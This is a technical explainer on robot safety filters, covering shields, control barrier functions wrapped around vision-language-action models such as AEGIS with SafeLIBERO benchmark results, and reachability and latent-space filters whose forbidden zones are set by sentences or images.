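Richer rules barely slow the robot, but they can make a shield impractical to build. Bloem and colleagues tested combinations of rules for a component that shares a data connection among parts of a chip:

| Rules combined | States needed to track them | Input and output signals | Time to build the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 0.1 s |
| 3 | 12 | 6 | 0.1 s |
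| 3 | 15 | 8 | 65 s |
| 4 | 18 | 7 | 242 s |
| 3 | 17 | 9 | More than an hour |

The number of rules matters less than how much information the shield has to store and how many signals it handles. These early shields also tracked everything the faulty design might have been meant to do, which roughly quadrupled the worst-case time with each additional state. Alshiekh and colleagues left out this tracking, and their shields took two seconds or less. According to Könighofer and colleagues, current methods can handle environments with billions of states, though real applications may need far more.

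Deadlines can also make a shield slow to build. One of SafeTap's example rules requires the robot to return to a walk "eventually" after a disturbance. No 20-second run can break that rule, because the robot could always comply later. A deadline makes the rule enforceable, but the shield then has to count steps. For one type of rule, Bloem and colleagues needed 5.4 seconds to build a shield with a deadline of 12 steps, 38 seconds for 14 and 377 seconds for 16. At 50 Hz, 16 steps last only about a third of a second. Shields for other types of rule were much faster to build, and one with a deadline of 256 steps took about half a minute.

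In the worst case, the time needed to build a shield like SafeTap's grows doubly exponentially with the size of the rules. The function 2^(2^n), for example, rises from 65,536 at n = 4 to about 4.3 billion at n = 5. Rodríguez and Sánchez say the problem remains manageable when actions and readings have few bits, but they do not report how long their shield took to build.

SafeTap leaves out some information to keep the number of bits small. Its readings include the distance to an obstacle but not its direction, so no rule can treat an obstacle ahead differently from one behind. Rodríguez and Sánchez say a VLA model could use the same kind of shield if it chose from a short list of discrete actions. Most VLA models instead output continuous movements, for which engineers usually use geometry-based filters.

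## How AEGIS puts control barrier functions around a vision-language-action model

A VLA model for a robot arm typically commands a velocity for the gripper. Filters for such commands often use a control barrier function (CBF), a formula that turns the distance to an obstacle into a limit on how fast the arm may approach it. In *VLSA*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) put such a filter around an existing VLA model without retraining it, and named the system AEGIS. Other groups have since retested it, extended it and found some of its weaknesses.

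### Slowing down as the gap closes

A CBF is a function h of the robot's state that is positive inside the safe set, zero at its edge and negative outside. In the simplest case, h is the gap between the gripper and, say, a glass. The filter permits a command only if

dh/dt ≥ −αh

Here dh/dt is the rate at which h would change under that command, and α is a positive constant with units of 1/second. The gap can shrink no faster than α times its current size, so at the edge, where the gap is zero, it cannot shrink at all.

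To see why this keeps the robot safe, multiply h by e^(αt) and differentiate:

d/dt (h e^(αt)) = e^(αt) (dh/dt + αh) ≥ 0

The product never decreases, so h(t) ≥ h(0) e^(−αt). A robot that starts with a positive gap therefore always keeps one.

*Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces the idea to a theorem that Nagumo proved in the 1940s, which says that a system stays in a set exactly when h is not decreasing at the set's edge. Nagumo's condition allows the robot to reach the edge at full speed and then stop instantly, which few machines can do. Some later methods forbade h to decrease anywhere, so a gripper a metre from the glass could never get closer. The CBF condition is stricter than Nagumo's and looser than those later ones. If sensor noise lets the robot slip past the edge, h becomes negative, and the CBF condition forces it to rise until the robot is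 back inside.

The filter has to find the permitted command closest to the nominal one, u_nom. It does so by solving a quadratic program, an optimization problem with a squared distance to minimize and linear limits:

u_safe = the u that minimizes ‖u − u_nom‖², subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh

With one stationary obstacle, a short formula gives the answer. If n is the direction pointing straight away from the obstacle, then

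u_safe = u_nom + max(0, −αh − n·u_nom) n

Suppose the gap is 3 cm, α is 10 per second and the VLA commands an approach at 0.5 m/s. The gap may shrink at no more than 10 × 0.03 = 0.3 m/s, so the filter slows the approach to 0.3 m/s. If the command also included 0.4 m/s of sideways motion, the filter would leave that unchanged, and the gripper would begin to move around the glass.

If the command has no sideways component, the gripper creeps up to the obstacle and stays there, so the arm is safe but may never finish its task. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) attributes this deadlock to the filter considering only the next action.

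The example also assumes that the arm can change speed instantly. For a heavier machine, h has to account for the braking distance. The robot from the first section, which moves at 2 m/s and needs 0.5 m to stop, has h = 0.1 m when it is 0.6 m from the wall. Ames and colleagues give a general method of choosing an evading manoeuvre, such as braking or swerving, and defining h as the smallest clearance the robot would have if it began that manoeuvre now. Auto GCAS makes much the same calculation. The safe set defined this way is usually smaller than the largest possible one, which reachability analysis can compute.

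### What happens between two checks

The proof assumes the filter corrects the command continuously. In practice, the filter computes a command once per control step, and the arm follows it until the next step.

The arm in the example is 3 cm from the glass and moving at the permitted 0.3 m/s. If the filter checks every 50 milliseconds, the arm moves 1.5 cm before the next check. That leaves a gap of 1.5 cm, so the new limit is 0.15 m/s, and after another step the gap is 0.75 cm. The gap halves each time and never reaches zero. If the filter checks every 200 milliseconds, the arm would travel 6 cm between checks at 0.3 m/s, so it hits the glass halfway to the next check, even though it met the CBF condition at the last one.

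In general, each step multiplies the gap by 1 − αT, where T is the time between checks, so αT must not exceed 1. A designer with a slow filter can choose a smaller α, but the arm must then move more slowly. If each check took a second, as it might with a large model, α could be at most 1 per second, and the arm could approach from 3 cm away at no more than 3 cm/s.

This rule is enough for a straight approach at a steady speed, but when a rotating gripper moves past a curved object, the gap can start closing faster just after a check. *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (Breeden, Garg and Panagou, 2021) proves several conditions that also cover the time between checks. One of them keeps αT at or below 1 and lowers the speed limit by ½Tη, where η is the greatest rate at which the closing speed can grow. If η is 2 m/s², checking every 50 milliseconds lowers the limit by 0.05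 m/s, so the arm in the example may approach at up to 0.25 m/s.

Later work handles the same problem in other ways. *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024) compares the current value of h with its predicted value at the next check and adds a small allowance. *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) shows that fast enough sampling keeps a system within a slightly enlarged safe set, even if it sometimes crosses the original edge. A designer can therefore treat every obstacle as slightly bigger than it is.

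### How AEGIS filters a command

A filter that only handles geometry cannot tell the object the arm should pick up from the objects it should avoid. If it kept the gripper away from everything, the robot could not grasp anything. AEGIS leaves that distinction to a large model and consults it once, before the arm moves:

1. **Naming the hazard.** A vision-language model, GLM-4.5V, receives the instruction and a camera image. It names the single object most likely to get in the way, such as "red milk carton".
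2. **Finding it.** An object detector called GroundingDINO locates that phrase in the image and keeps the match with the highest confidence.
3. **Measuring it.** Two depth cameras supply points on the object's surface. The software discards the farthest 20% as likely errors and keeps the largest cluster of the rest.
4. **Wrapping it.** AEGIS fits the smallest ellipsoid that contains those points. A second ellipsoid, with half-widths of 6, 12 and 11 cm, surrounds the gripper.
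5. **Filtering.** For each command from the VLA, the quadratic program finds the nearest one that satisfies the CBF condition.

AEGIS computes h by placing a plane against the gripper's ellipsoid and measuring how far beyond the plane the obstacle's ellipsoid lies. If a plane fits between the two shapes, they cannot touch. AEGIS also tilts the plane as the arm moves so that it does not underestimate the gap.

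The fifth step takes 0.356 milliseconds on a workstation graphics card, about 1/47 of the time the VLA needs. AEGIS runs at 20 Hz with α = 10 per second, the same values used in the safe version of the example.

### The SafeLIBERO results

Hu and colleagues tested AEGIS in simulation with π0.5, a VLA from Physical Intelligence. The LIBERO benchmark of tabletop tasks rarely puts anything in the arm's way, so they built a version called SafeLIBERO, which adds an everyday object to 16 tasks, either near the target or directly in the arm's path. The two placements give 32 scenarios, and they ran each one 50 times, for 1,600 episodes. In one set of tests the gripper could move but not rotate, and in another it had its full range of motion.

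| Motion allowed | Controller | Collision-free episodes | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation only | π0.5 alone | 18.7% | 50.9% |
| Translation only | With AEGIS | 77.9% | 68.1% |
| Full motion | π0.5 alone | 17.1% | 57.8% |
| Full motion | With AEGIS | 68.9% | 67.5% |

The filter improved task completion as well as safety. Without it, the arm often knocked over an obstacle, which then hid the object the arm was supposed to pick up.

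A collision does not end an episode, so a completed task may still include one. In *VLPSA*, Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) reran AEGIS with full motion and counted the episodes that were both successful and free of collisions. They modified the scoring, ran the filter at 100 Hz and gave it the correct name of each obstacle. AEGIS completed 68.1% of tasks and avoided collisions in 73.0% of episodes, but did both in only 54.4%. That is still about three times the unfiltered policy's 18.3%.

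### What the theorem assumes

Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper will never collide with the obstacle if their assumptions hold. The system must identify and locate the obstacle accurately, clean up the depth data precisely, and completely enclose the obstacle and the gripper in the two ellipsoids. The gripper must also start in a collision-free position, and the program must always enforce the CBF condition. Several other conditions are built into the model of motion, and Agarwal (2026) lists them in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* for an extension of AEGIS that uses the same kind of barrier.

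| Assumption | Why it can fail in use |
|---|---|
| The vision-language model names the object the arm would otherwise hit | It can pick the wrong object, and it names only one when there may be two |
| The ellipsoid encloses the whole obstacle | Two cameras may not show every side, and some of the discarded points may belong to the object |
| The obstacle stays where it was | AEGIS fits the ellipsoid only once, at the start |
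| The filter corrects the command continuously | It does so 20 times a second |
| The arm carries out each command exactly | A lower-level controller follows the command with some error |
| A permitted command always exists | Speed limits, or several constraints at once, can leave none |

Even if every assumption held, the theorem would cover only the gripper and the one named object. The forearm or anything the gripper is holding could still hit that object.

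Hu and colleagues attribute most of the remaining collisions to perception: naming the wrong object, locating it badly or underestimating its size. They mention collisions by other parts of the arm as an occasional cause. Agarwal's experiments on SafeLIBERO allow a rough comparison of the two causes. The unfiltered policy disturbed the obstacle in 83.44% of episodes, and the filtered versions did so at these rates:

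| Source of the obstacle's shape and position | Guarding the gripper only | Guarding gripper, wrist and forearm |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras | 31.31% | 25.19% |
| Exact values from the simulator | 21.94% | 14.44% |

Perfect perception lowers the collision rate by 9 to 11 percentage points, and guarding more of the arm lowers it by 6 to 8, so perception seems to be the somewhat larger problem. With both improvements, a seventh of episodes still count as collisions, partly because the benchmark counts any episode in which the obstacle moves by more than a millimetre. The held object may also contribute.

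### Guarding more than the gripper

Agarwal's filter places five ellipsoids on the arm: one on the gripper, one on the wrist and three overlapping ones along the forearm. It does not cover the elbow or upper arm. Each ellipsoid adds one CBF condition to the quadratic program, which must return a single command that satisfies all five. On a laptop processor, a check takes 2.0 milliseconds at the median and 2.2 at the 99th percentile.

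An object in the gripper can hit an obstacle that the gripper itself avoids, and the simulated obstacles often stand along the route the arm takes while carrying something. Wilkinson and colleagues handle this with a different barrier. Their system divides the workspace into small cubes, marks the ones that contain something, and solves Poisson's equation, a standard equation of physics, over the free space. The solution is zero at every surface and positive everywhere else, so it can serve as h for all obstacles at once. The filter applies the CBF condition at hundreds of points on the arm, and when the gripper closes on an object, it adds points on that object.

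Smaller cubes show the gaps in a cluttered scene more precisely but slow the calculation. With 1 cm cubes throughout a workspace 2.4 metres wide, a full calculation took 262 milliseconds. Using 3 cm cubes for most of the space and 1 cm cubes only around the task reduced this to 8.5 milliseconds.

On SafeLIBERO, the method avoided collisions in 91.2% of episodes, compared with 76.7% when it ignored held objects and 73.0% for AEGIS. But it completed only 55.5% of tasks, compared with 68.1% for AEGIS. The share of episodes that were both safe and successful was about the same, at 52.1% for the method and 54.4% for AEGIS. With the stricter filter, more failures are unfinished tasks and fewer are collisions, which is preferable when the obstacle is a person's hand but not when it is an empty carton.

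Wilkinson and colleagues explain why some collisions still happen even when the filter covers the whole arm. The filter cannot protect against an obstacle that the cameras never see, or allow for an object that slips in the gripper. The simulator also sometimes registers contact between shapes that are not visibly touching, and the resulting forces can push the arm off course.

### When the hazard moves

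AEGIS keeps its ellipsoid where the hazard was at the start. Repeating the whole assessment at every step would take far too long, because in Agarwal's set-up naming the hazard took 1,146 milliseconds and detecting it took another 458. Agarwal therefore keeps the original ellipsoid and moves its centre using optical flow, which follows small patches of an image from one frame to the next. Each update takes about 3 milliseconds and happens at every fifth control step.

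The simulated tests used six conditions, including ones where the hazard stayed still, circled, or moved back and forth. On average across all six, the hazard was disturbed in 65.62% of episodes without the filter and 27.27% with it.

 AEGIS, in the same tests, came to 35.74%. The share of tasks completed barely changed, from 62.93% to 61.38%.

In a test on a small physical arm, a person carried a bottle or box across the arm's path. The arm touched the object in 3 of 16 episodes with the filter and 11 of 16 without it, and finished the task in 11 episodes with the filter and 13 without. A difference in contacts this large would arise by chance only about once in 90 such trials, though the person cannot have moved the object along exactly the same path each time.

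More frequent tracking would not have helped much. The collision rate stayed between about 23% and 25% whether the tracker updated at every control step or once a second, and rose to 28% only when it updated every two seconds. The tracker's position error of almost 5 cm mattered more than how often it updated. But the simulated hazards moved at 5 cm/s, so they covered only 1.25 cm in the 0.25 s between updates, while a person walking at 1.6 m/s would cover 40 cm.

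The program also has no term for the hazard's speed. Suppose the gap is 3 cm again and the hazard is approaching at 0.2 m/s. The arm should then approach at no more than 0.1 m/s, but a filter that treats the hazard as stationary still allows 0.3 m/s.

Faster tracking cannot correct a wrong name either. In 6 of 624 episodes, the vision-language model produced a plausible but incorrect phrase, so the filter guarded the wrong object for the whole episode.

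### Reading the target from the policy's attention

Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Model Already Knows*, do not use a separate vision-language model. The policy they study, π0.5, has many attention heads, which weight parts of an image by relevance. They found that one of these heads reliably points to the object the policy is about to approach. Their filter reads this head at every step and treats everything except that object as an obstacle. If two objects' scores are too close, the filter treats both as obstacles.

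Park and colleagues compared their filter with a stand-in for AEGIS that received the obstacle's exact position at the start and never updated it. When obstacles moved, their filter collided in 27% of episodes, averaged over the four groups of tasks, and the stand-in in 71%. The stand-in did somewhat better when obstacles stood still, colliding in 21% of episodes compared with the filter's 27%. Constant updating helps when obstacles move, but reading the target from attention introduces some errors.

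Reading the attention head takes 0.8 milliseconds. Tracking the objects and solving the program bring the average total to 49.3 milliseconds of a 50-millisecond control step, so some steps probably overrun. Park and colleagues suggest a lighter object detector, which would leave more time.

A deeper weakness is that the filter identifies the target from the attention of the policy it is supposed to check. If the policy misinterprets an instruction and reaches for a full wine glass, its attention will probably be on the glass, so the filter will exempt the glass from protection. AEGIS uses a separate model, which can at least identify a different target from the policy's.

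The attention signal could also serve as a warning. In 80 episodes of long tasks, the policy's early attention to the target was higher in successful runs than in failed ones. If one successful run were compared with one failed run, the successful run would have the higher attention 89% of the time. When the signal is weak, a robot might pause and consult a slower model before it picks anything up.

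### When no command is permitted

A quadratic program with several conditions can have no solution. For example, a gripper might have a shelf 2 cm to its right and a hand 2 cm to its left, with the hand moving towards it at 0.5 m/s. With α = 10 per second, neither gap may shrink faster than 0.2 m/s. The gripper must therefore move right at 0.3 m/s or more to meet the condition for the hand, but at 0.2 m/s or less to meet the condition for the shelf.

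In this situation, Agarwal's filter logs the event and passes the VLA's original command to the arm. This is hard to defend, because it removes the protection just when the arm is likely to be closest to something. The filter could instead hold the arm still until the next tracking update, which would lose only a quarter of a second. A pause that short weakens the argument that a robot would get little done if it froze each time a tracking error made an ellipsoid jump on top of the arm.

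Park and colleagues instead command an emergency stop, which is a sensible default for an arm bolted to a table. In the example, the hand would still reach the gripper 40 milliseconds later, but the gripper would not be moving towards it.

*LIBERO-Safety* (2026) describes a program with a slack variable, which lets the arm violate a condition at a heavy penalty, so the program always has a solution. In the example, it would move the gripper right at about 0.25 m/s and exceed each limit by 0.05, which is probably the least harmful choice. But the condition is no longer guaranteed to hold, and a badly chosen penalty could let the arm violate it to make progress on the task when it has no need to. Wilkinson and colleagues use slack only for following the VLA's path and keep the safety conditions strict. Their program can then always resolve a conflict between the task and safety, but it may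 have no solution when two safety conditions conflict.

The most thorough approach is to stay out of states that have no permitted command. *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (2020) builds the safe set around a backup controller whose command also stays fixed between checks. The backup's command is permitted from any state in that set, so the program always has at least one permitted command as long as the model is accurate. As with Simplex, this leaves a smaller region to work in. The designer also has to assume a top speed for the hand.

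### When avoiding an obstacle confuses the policy

A filter can keep the arm safe and still cause the task to fail. On SafeLIBERO's long tasks, which have several stages, AEGIS lowered the success rate in the full-motion tests:

| Test on long tasks | π0.5 alone | With AEGIS |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, translation only | 35.8% | 43.8% |
| Hu and colleagues, full motion | 54.3% | 46.3% |
| Wilkinson and colleagues, full motion | 39.5% | 45.0% |

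Success with AEGIS hardly differs between the three tests, but the unfiltered policy did much better in the second test than in the other two. Full motion helped the unfiltered arm in that test far more than it helped the filtered one. The drop did not recur when Wilkinson and colleagues repeated the comparison, although their changes to the scoring may be part of the reason.

Hu and colleagues attribute such failures to the policy's training. To avoid an obstacle, the filter may lift the arm to a height that rarely appears in the training demonstrations. The policy then behaves erratically and may never get back to the task. English and colleagues add that a long task takes the arm past obstacles repeatedly, so the disturbances accumulate. If the policy recovered from 85% of detours, for example, it would get through four in a row only 52% of the time. The same problem appears in another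 form in Agarwal's results, where the share of episodes in which the arm avoided the hazard but failed the task rose from 1.5% to 21.94% with five ellipsoids.

One remedy is to correct the movement while the policy is still producing it. π0.5 starts with random numbers and refines them in ten rounds into a chunk of ten actions. English and colleagues check the path after each round and correct any part that would come too close to an obstacle, so the policy can adapt the rest of the chunk in the next round. On long tasks with translation only, their method had a success rate of 76.75%, compared with 43.75% for AEGIS. The comparison is somewhat uneven because their method received exact obstacle positions from the simulator, while AEGIS had to estimate them. But exact positions did not raise task success in Agarwal's tests, so they probably do not explain most of the gain.

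Another approach is to keep the robot on the path the policy intended. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025) compares a path-keeping filter with a CBF on a sorting task with a person nearby. The robot succeeded in 80% of runs with the path-keeping filter and 43% with the CBF, which often pushed it into positions from which the policy could not recover. The path-keeping check was also faster, taking 0.20 milliseconds against 0.64. It suits hazards that move away by themselves, as people usually do, but the robot can't go around an obstacle that stays on its path, such as a bottle, and can only wait.

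Developers can also train the policy to cope with the filter's corrections. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) uses a fixed number of demonstrations to show varied ways of doing a task instead of repeating the usual one, so that fewer corrections put the robot in an unfamiliar situation. Cinun and Hu (2026), in *SAFTER*, train a simulated four-legged robot with the filter switched on and give the learning algorithm information about how the filter changes each action. When they removed that information, the success rate in their hardest unfamiliar setting fell from 61.4% to 6.2%. Their filter also checks whether a backup manoeuvre would still work after the next action, because an ordinary CBF filter can approve an action that is safe in itself but leaves the robot with no safe way to continue.

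## How reachability filters take forbidden zones set in words

A control barrier function limits how fast a robot may approach the edge of a safe set, but a designer has to supply the set. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes the largest safe set that the robot's motors allow. Engineers usually run this computation before the robot moves, so they have to know every forbidden place in advance. Newer filters accept a restriction during operation, as a sentence or a picture, so someone who has just spilled coffee on the floor can tell the robot to avoid it.

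### Working backwards from failure

The computation starts from a failure set, which contains the states that are harmful in themselves, such as touching a wall. A function g(s) measures how far state s is from failure, and it is zero or negative inside the failure set. The value function V(s) is the smallest value g will ever reach if the robot starts from s and uses its best possible control against the worst possible disturbances. If V(s) is 0.3 m, the robot can always stay at least 30 cm from the failure set. If V(s) is zero or less, a bad enough disturbance can force a failure whatever the robot does.

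The value function satisfies this equation:

V(s) = min{ g(s), max over a of min over d of V(f(s, a, d)) }

Here a is the robot's command, d is the disturbance, and f is the model that predicts the next state. A state is only as safe as the worse of its present margin and the best future the robot can secure from it. Because V appears on both sides of the equation, a program starts with V = g and applies the equation to every state repeatedly until V stops changing, much like the backward search that builds a shield.

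Take the robot from the first section, which drives at a wall at 2 m/s and can brake at 4 m/s². With time steps of 0.25 seconds, full braking removes 1 m/s per step. The robot covers 0.375 m while slowing from 2 to 1 m/s and another 0.125 m before it stands still. The program finds these distances from the wall within which the robot is doomed:

| Pass | Standing still | At 1 m/s | At 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
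| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.125 m | 0.375 m |
| 2 | 0 | 0.125 m | 0.5 m |
| 3 | 0 | 0.125 m | 0.5 m |

The third pass changes nothing, so the computation is complete. For this robot, the answer can also be written as V = x − v²/(2b), where x is the distance to the wall, v is the speed and b is the braking deceleration.

If a slope can push the robot towards the wall with up to 1 m/s², only 3 m/s² of braking is certain, and the line moves from 0.5 m to 0.67 m. A robot 0.6 m from the wall can stop with 10 cm to spare on a level floor, but it will hit the wall if the slope is as bad as the designers allowed for.

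The filter passes the nominal command unless V would be zero or less at the next state. Otherwise it applies the command that keeps V highest, which here means full braking. Until then the robot may drive at the wall at full speed, while a CBF filter would already be slowing it down. As with Auto GCAS, acting this late leaves little room for error, so designers usually set the filter to intervene at a small positive value of V. At 2 m/s and 20 checks a second, that value should be at least 10 cm, the distance the robot covers between checks.

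### A fast lookup and a slow computation

At runtime, the filter reads V from a stored table. For a robot described by three numbers, it finds the eight nearest entries and averages them, which takes a small processor almost no time. Filling in the table is much harder, because every additional variable multiplies its size. With 100 values per variable, the tables have these sizes:

| Machine | Variables | Entries |
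|---|---|---|
| Robot braking in a straight line | 2 | 10,000 |
| Wheeled robot with position and heading | 3 | 1 million |
| The same robot with its speed included | 4 | 100 million |
| Drone with position, orientation and the rates of both | 12 | 10²⁴ |

The program has to visit every entry on every pass and compare the available commands and disturbances at each one. Exact reachability is therefore practical for a floor robot, but for a drone with a full flight model, engineers have to simplify the model or accept an approximation.

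### Adding a zone while the robot drives

Santos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback*, let a person add to the failure set of a moving robot with a sentence such as "Avoid the area surrounded by caution tape". Their system handles it in three steps:

1. **Finding the zone.** OWLv2, a vision-language model that locates objects from a description, draws boxes around the matching parts of the camera image.
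2. **Placing it on the map.** A depth camera shows how far away those parts are, and the software projects the boxes onto the floor plan. It ignores anything beyond a set distance, where it might mistake free floor for part of the zone.
3. **Updating the value function.** The program adds the zone to the failure set and recomputes V, starting from the old values instead of from g.

A coffee spill in one corner barely affects the rest of a building, so most of the old values are still right and the program needs fewer passes. In one simulated test, the update took three seconds.

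The robot's model has three variables, two for position and one for heading. It assumes the robot can change speed instantly, which is reasonable for a light robot moving at up to 1 m/s. For a heavy robot, speed would have to be a fourth variable. With 100 values for speed, the table would be 100 times larger and the update would probably take minutes.

Santos and colleagues tested four set-ups in two simulated homes. The person wanted the robot to stay out of an exercise area in one home and off an expensive rug in the other. A robot that maps only solid obstacles treats a rug or a mat as open floor.

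| Set-up | Exercise area | Rug |
|---|---|---|
| Path planner with the obstacle map only | Entered the zone | Entered the zone |
| Planner and filter with the obstacle map only | Entered the zone | Entered the zone |
| Planner with the spoken zone, no filter | Collided | Entered the zone |
| Filter with the spoken zone | Stayed out | Stayed out |

The successful filter was in control for 24% of the drive in the first home and 62% in the second. It therefore did much of the navigation in the second home, although it is designed only to avoid failure, not to reach the goal.

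On a physical LoCoBot, a small wheeled robot, the filter kept the robot out of a taped-off area, and the drive took 26.2 seconds. Without the filter, a planner that had only the obstacle map drove through the area and took 17.6 seconds, and a planner that had the forbidden zone hit an obstacle. There is only one outcome per set-up, so the results show that the method can work but not how often it fails.

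### What protects the robot during the update

The filter uses the old value function until the new one is ready. The old function still keeps the robot off the walls but does not account for the spill. In three seconds, the simulated robot can travel 3 m at full speed, and the LoCoBot, limited to 0.5 m/s, can travel 1.5 m. The three seconds do not include the time OWLv2 needs to find the zone.

Santos and colleagues measured the effect by giving the sentence 6, 9 or 12 seconds into a drive towards the exercise area. The filter kept the robot out when the update finished in time. At 12 seconds the warning came too late, and the robot entered the zone. The filter then steered it out as quickly as it could, which is still useful if the robot has driven onto a rug but may not be near a staircase.

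Using the unfinished values to fill the gap would be unsafe. V falls towards its final value as the passes continue, so a partial answer overstates how safe the robot is. In the braking example, the first pass puts the line for 2 m/s at 0.375 m, and a robot that used this number would hit the wall.

A robot that can stand still can stay safe by stopping when a person names a new zone and waiting for the update. A three-second wait matters little for a cleaning robot. The pauses would become annoying if the zone kept growing as more of it came into camera range, since each enlargement requires another update. As a compromise, the robot could drive slowly during each update and treat a generous circle around the detected object as forbidden.

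The filter's proof also covers only the zone the vision-language model draws. For "floor mat and weights", the model marked an area 0.83 times the size of the real zone, so the robot could still enter part of the real zone. For the vaguer "exercise station", the marked area was 4.04 times the real size and took up most of the room. In the final version of their paper, Santos and colleagues (2025) call calibrating the model's output crucial.

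The system adds zones to the failure set but never removes them. A puddle's location therefore stays forbidden after someone mops it up, as does anything the model marked by mistake. Each zone is an area on a floor plan, though, so a person could look at it and correct it.

### Hazards that a floor plan cannot show

Some failures can't be described by a simple shape. A robot that lifts an open bag of sweets by the wrong end may spill them, depending on the bag's stiffness, the grip and the speed of the lift. Nobody can easily write a g that defines this failure, or an f that predicts how the bag will fold, but a person can tell from a photograph whether sweets are on the table.

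In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) learn both functions from data. An encoder compresses the camera images into a list of numbers called a latent. A world model, a neural network trained on recordings of the robot, predicts the next latent from the current latent and a command. A classifier trained on images people labelled safe or failed serves as g.

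The value function follows nearly the same equation as before, but a table is out of the question. One of the latents had 544 numbers, and even with only two values for each, the table would need about 10¹⁶⁴ entries. A neural network therefore learns an approximation by trial and error inside the world model's predictions:

V(z) = (1 − γ) ℓ(z) + γ min{ ℓ(z), max over a of V(z′) }

Here z is the latent, ℓ is the classifier's score, and z′ is the predicted next latent. The constant γ, slightly below 1, gives the distant future less weight, which makes the learning converge to a single answer. The same training produces a fallback, a second network that picks the command with the highest value.

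Nakamura and colleagues first tried this on a simulated car avoiding a round obstacle, where they could compute the exact answer. The learned fallback avoided the obstacle from 240 of 250 starting states that were truly safe. A similar network with access to the car's exact position did so from 246. In a harder simulation, an arm had to lift a block from between two others without knocking them over. The filter reduced failures from 36% to 20% of 50 runs. In one recorded failure, V turned negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, while the classifier alone did not detect a failure until step 28, when they had fallen.

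The physical tests used an open bag of Skittles. The training data came from 1,300 recordings, 150 of which showed spills. Nakamura and colleagues trained a deliberately bad controller, using demonstrations in which the bag was secretly sealed, so that it learned to lift the bag by the closed end. This controller spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs on its own and in 4 with the filter, which checked its commands 15 times a second. In 3 of those 4 runs, it spilled only one sweet. The filter did not hinder a well-trained controller, which spilled one sweet in 15 runs with or without it.

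The filter also worked with Skittles bags of other colours and with a black cloth on the table. It failed with two kinds of M&M's, whose bags are stiffer. With one of them, it began to intervene before the spill, but too late to prevent it. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder recognised the bag as similar, but the world model had not been trained on how stiffer bags move. This is the wet-floor problem from the first section, but harder to notice because nobody wrote down an assumption about stiffness that an engineer could check.

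### Specifying the hazard with a picture or a sentence

The Skittles filter protects against one kind of failure, which is set during training. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user choose the failure at runtime by supplying an image of it, such as sweets in a part of the table that should stay clear. During training, it treats random images from the recordings, one at a time, as the forbidden outcome, so the value function learns to take the forbidden image as an input. A new restriction therefore doesn't need a three-second update.

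The filter also needs a cut-off for similarity to the forbidden image. Comparing raw latents worked badly, because two latents can be close for reasons unrelated to where the sweets are. Agrawal and colleagues therefore trained an extra network to measure the relevant similarity, and set the cut-off using examples a person had labelled as matching or not. When they calibrated the same filter in a simulated driving task for forbidden circles of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 m, the car's closest approach averaged 0.38, 0.48 and 0.57 m.

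When a physical arm swept sweets across a table, the filter kept them outside the forbidden distance in at least about 98% of cases. Agrawal and colleagues had trained separate fixed filters for three regions, and this filter also handled a region between them that none of the fixed filters covered. However, it works only for images like those in the world model's training data.

A sentence is more convenient than a picture because the user does not have to stage the accident first. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (August 2026), Tabbara, Yang and Sibai feed camera images and a sentence such as "avoid the milk box" into the vision-language part of the VLA model π0.5. Their value function takes the resulting latent as input, so the same scene can have a different value under a different sentence. If the nominal command scores too low, the filter samples several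 alternatives and picks the one closest to the nominal command that passes.

They tested it in simulation on 50 scenes per task, once with camera images and once with exact object positions from the simulator.

| Task and measure | No filter | Filter, exact positions | Filter, camera images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a block: hit a forbidden object | 76% | 46% | 46% |
| Moving a block: task completed | 100% | 60% | 40% |
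| Wiping a table: hit a forbidden object | 84% | 48% | 72% |
| Wiping a table: dirt removed | 62% | 9% | 6% |
| Stacking three blocks: grasped in the right order | 0% | 82% | 80% |
| Stacking three blocks: stack completed | 0% | 48% | 52% |

The stacking results are encouraging, because the controller always reached for the wrong block without the filter. The wiping results are poor. With camera images, the filter stopped nearly all of the cleaning, and the arm still hit a forbidden object in 72% of runs. Using exact positions instead improves the results, but not enough for perception errors to explain all of the failures.

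Tabbara and colleagues also tested whether the filter avoided only the object the sentence forbade or every object in view. When they steered the arm toward an object during the block-moving task, it hit the forbidden one in 26% of runs and touched the permitted one in 74%. For objects the filter had not been trained on, the rates were 52% and 60%. The filter barely distinguished between the two, so a user who names an unfamiliar object gets little protection.

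During training, the simulator defined failure from exact distances rather than from the sentence, because vision-language models were too unreliable. Tabbara and colleagues tested eleven of these models on 250 images with a failure and 250 without. The most accurate overall, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, recognised 56.4% of the failures. Another model recognised 85.6% but raised false alarms on about two-thirds of the safe images. A filter trained on labels from these models would treat many real accidents as safe, though newer models such as Gemini Robotics ER 2 may do better.

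### The dispute over what the proof covers

Supporters of latent filters argue that conventional methods protect only against failures that an engineer can express as geometry, and that a household robot will cause many others. Cutting spills from 11 to 4 is a gain if the alternative is no filter. A latent filter is also independent of the controller. Nakamura and colleagues used the same filter with a human operator and two neural networks.

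Critics reply that the theorem now applies only to the world model. Nakamura and colleagues accept this and write that their implementation "currently lacks formal assurances", since errors can enter through the world model, the classifier or the value function.

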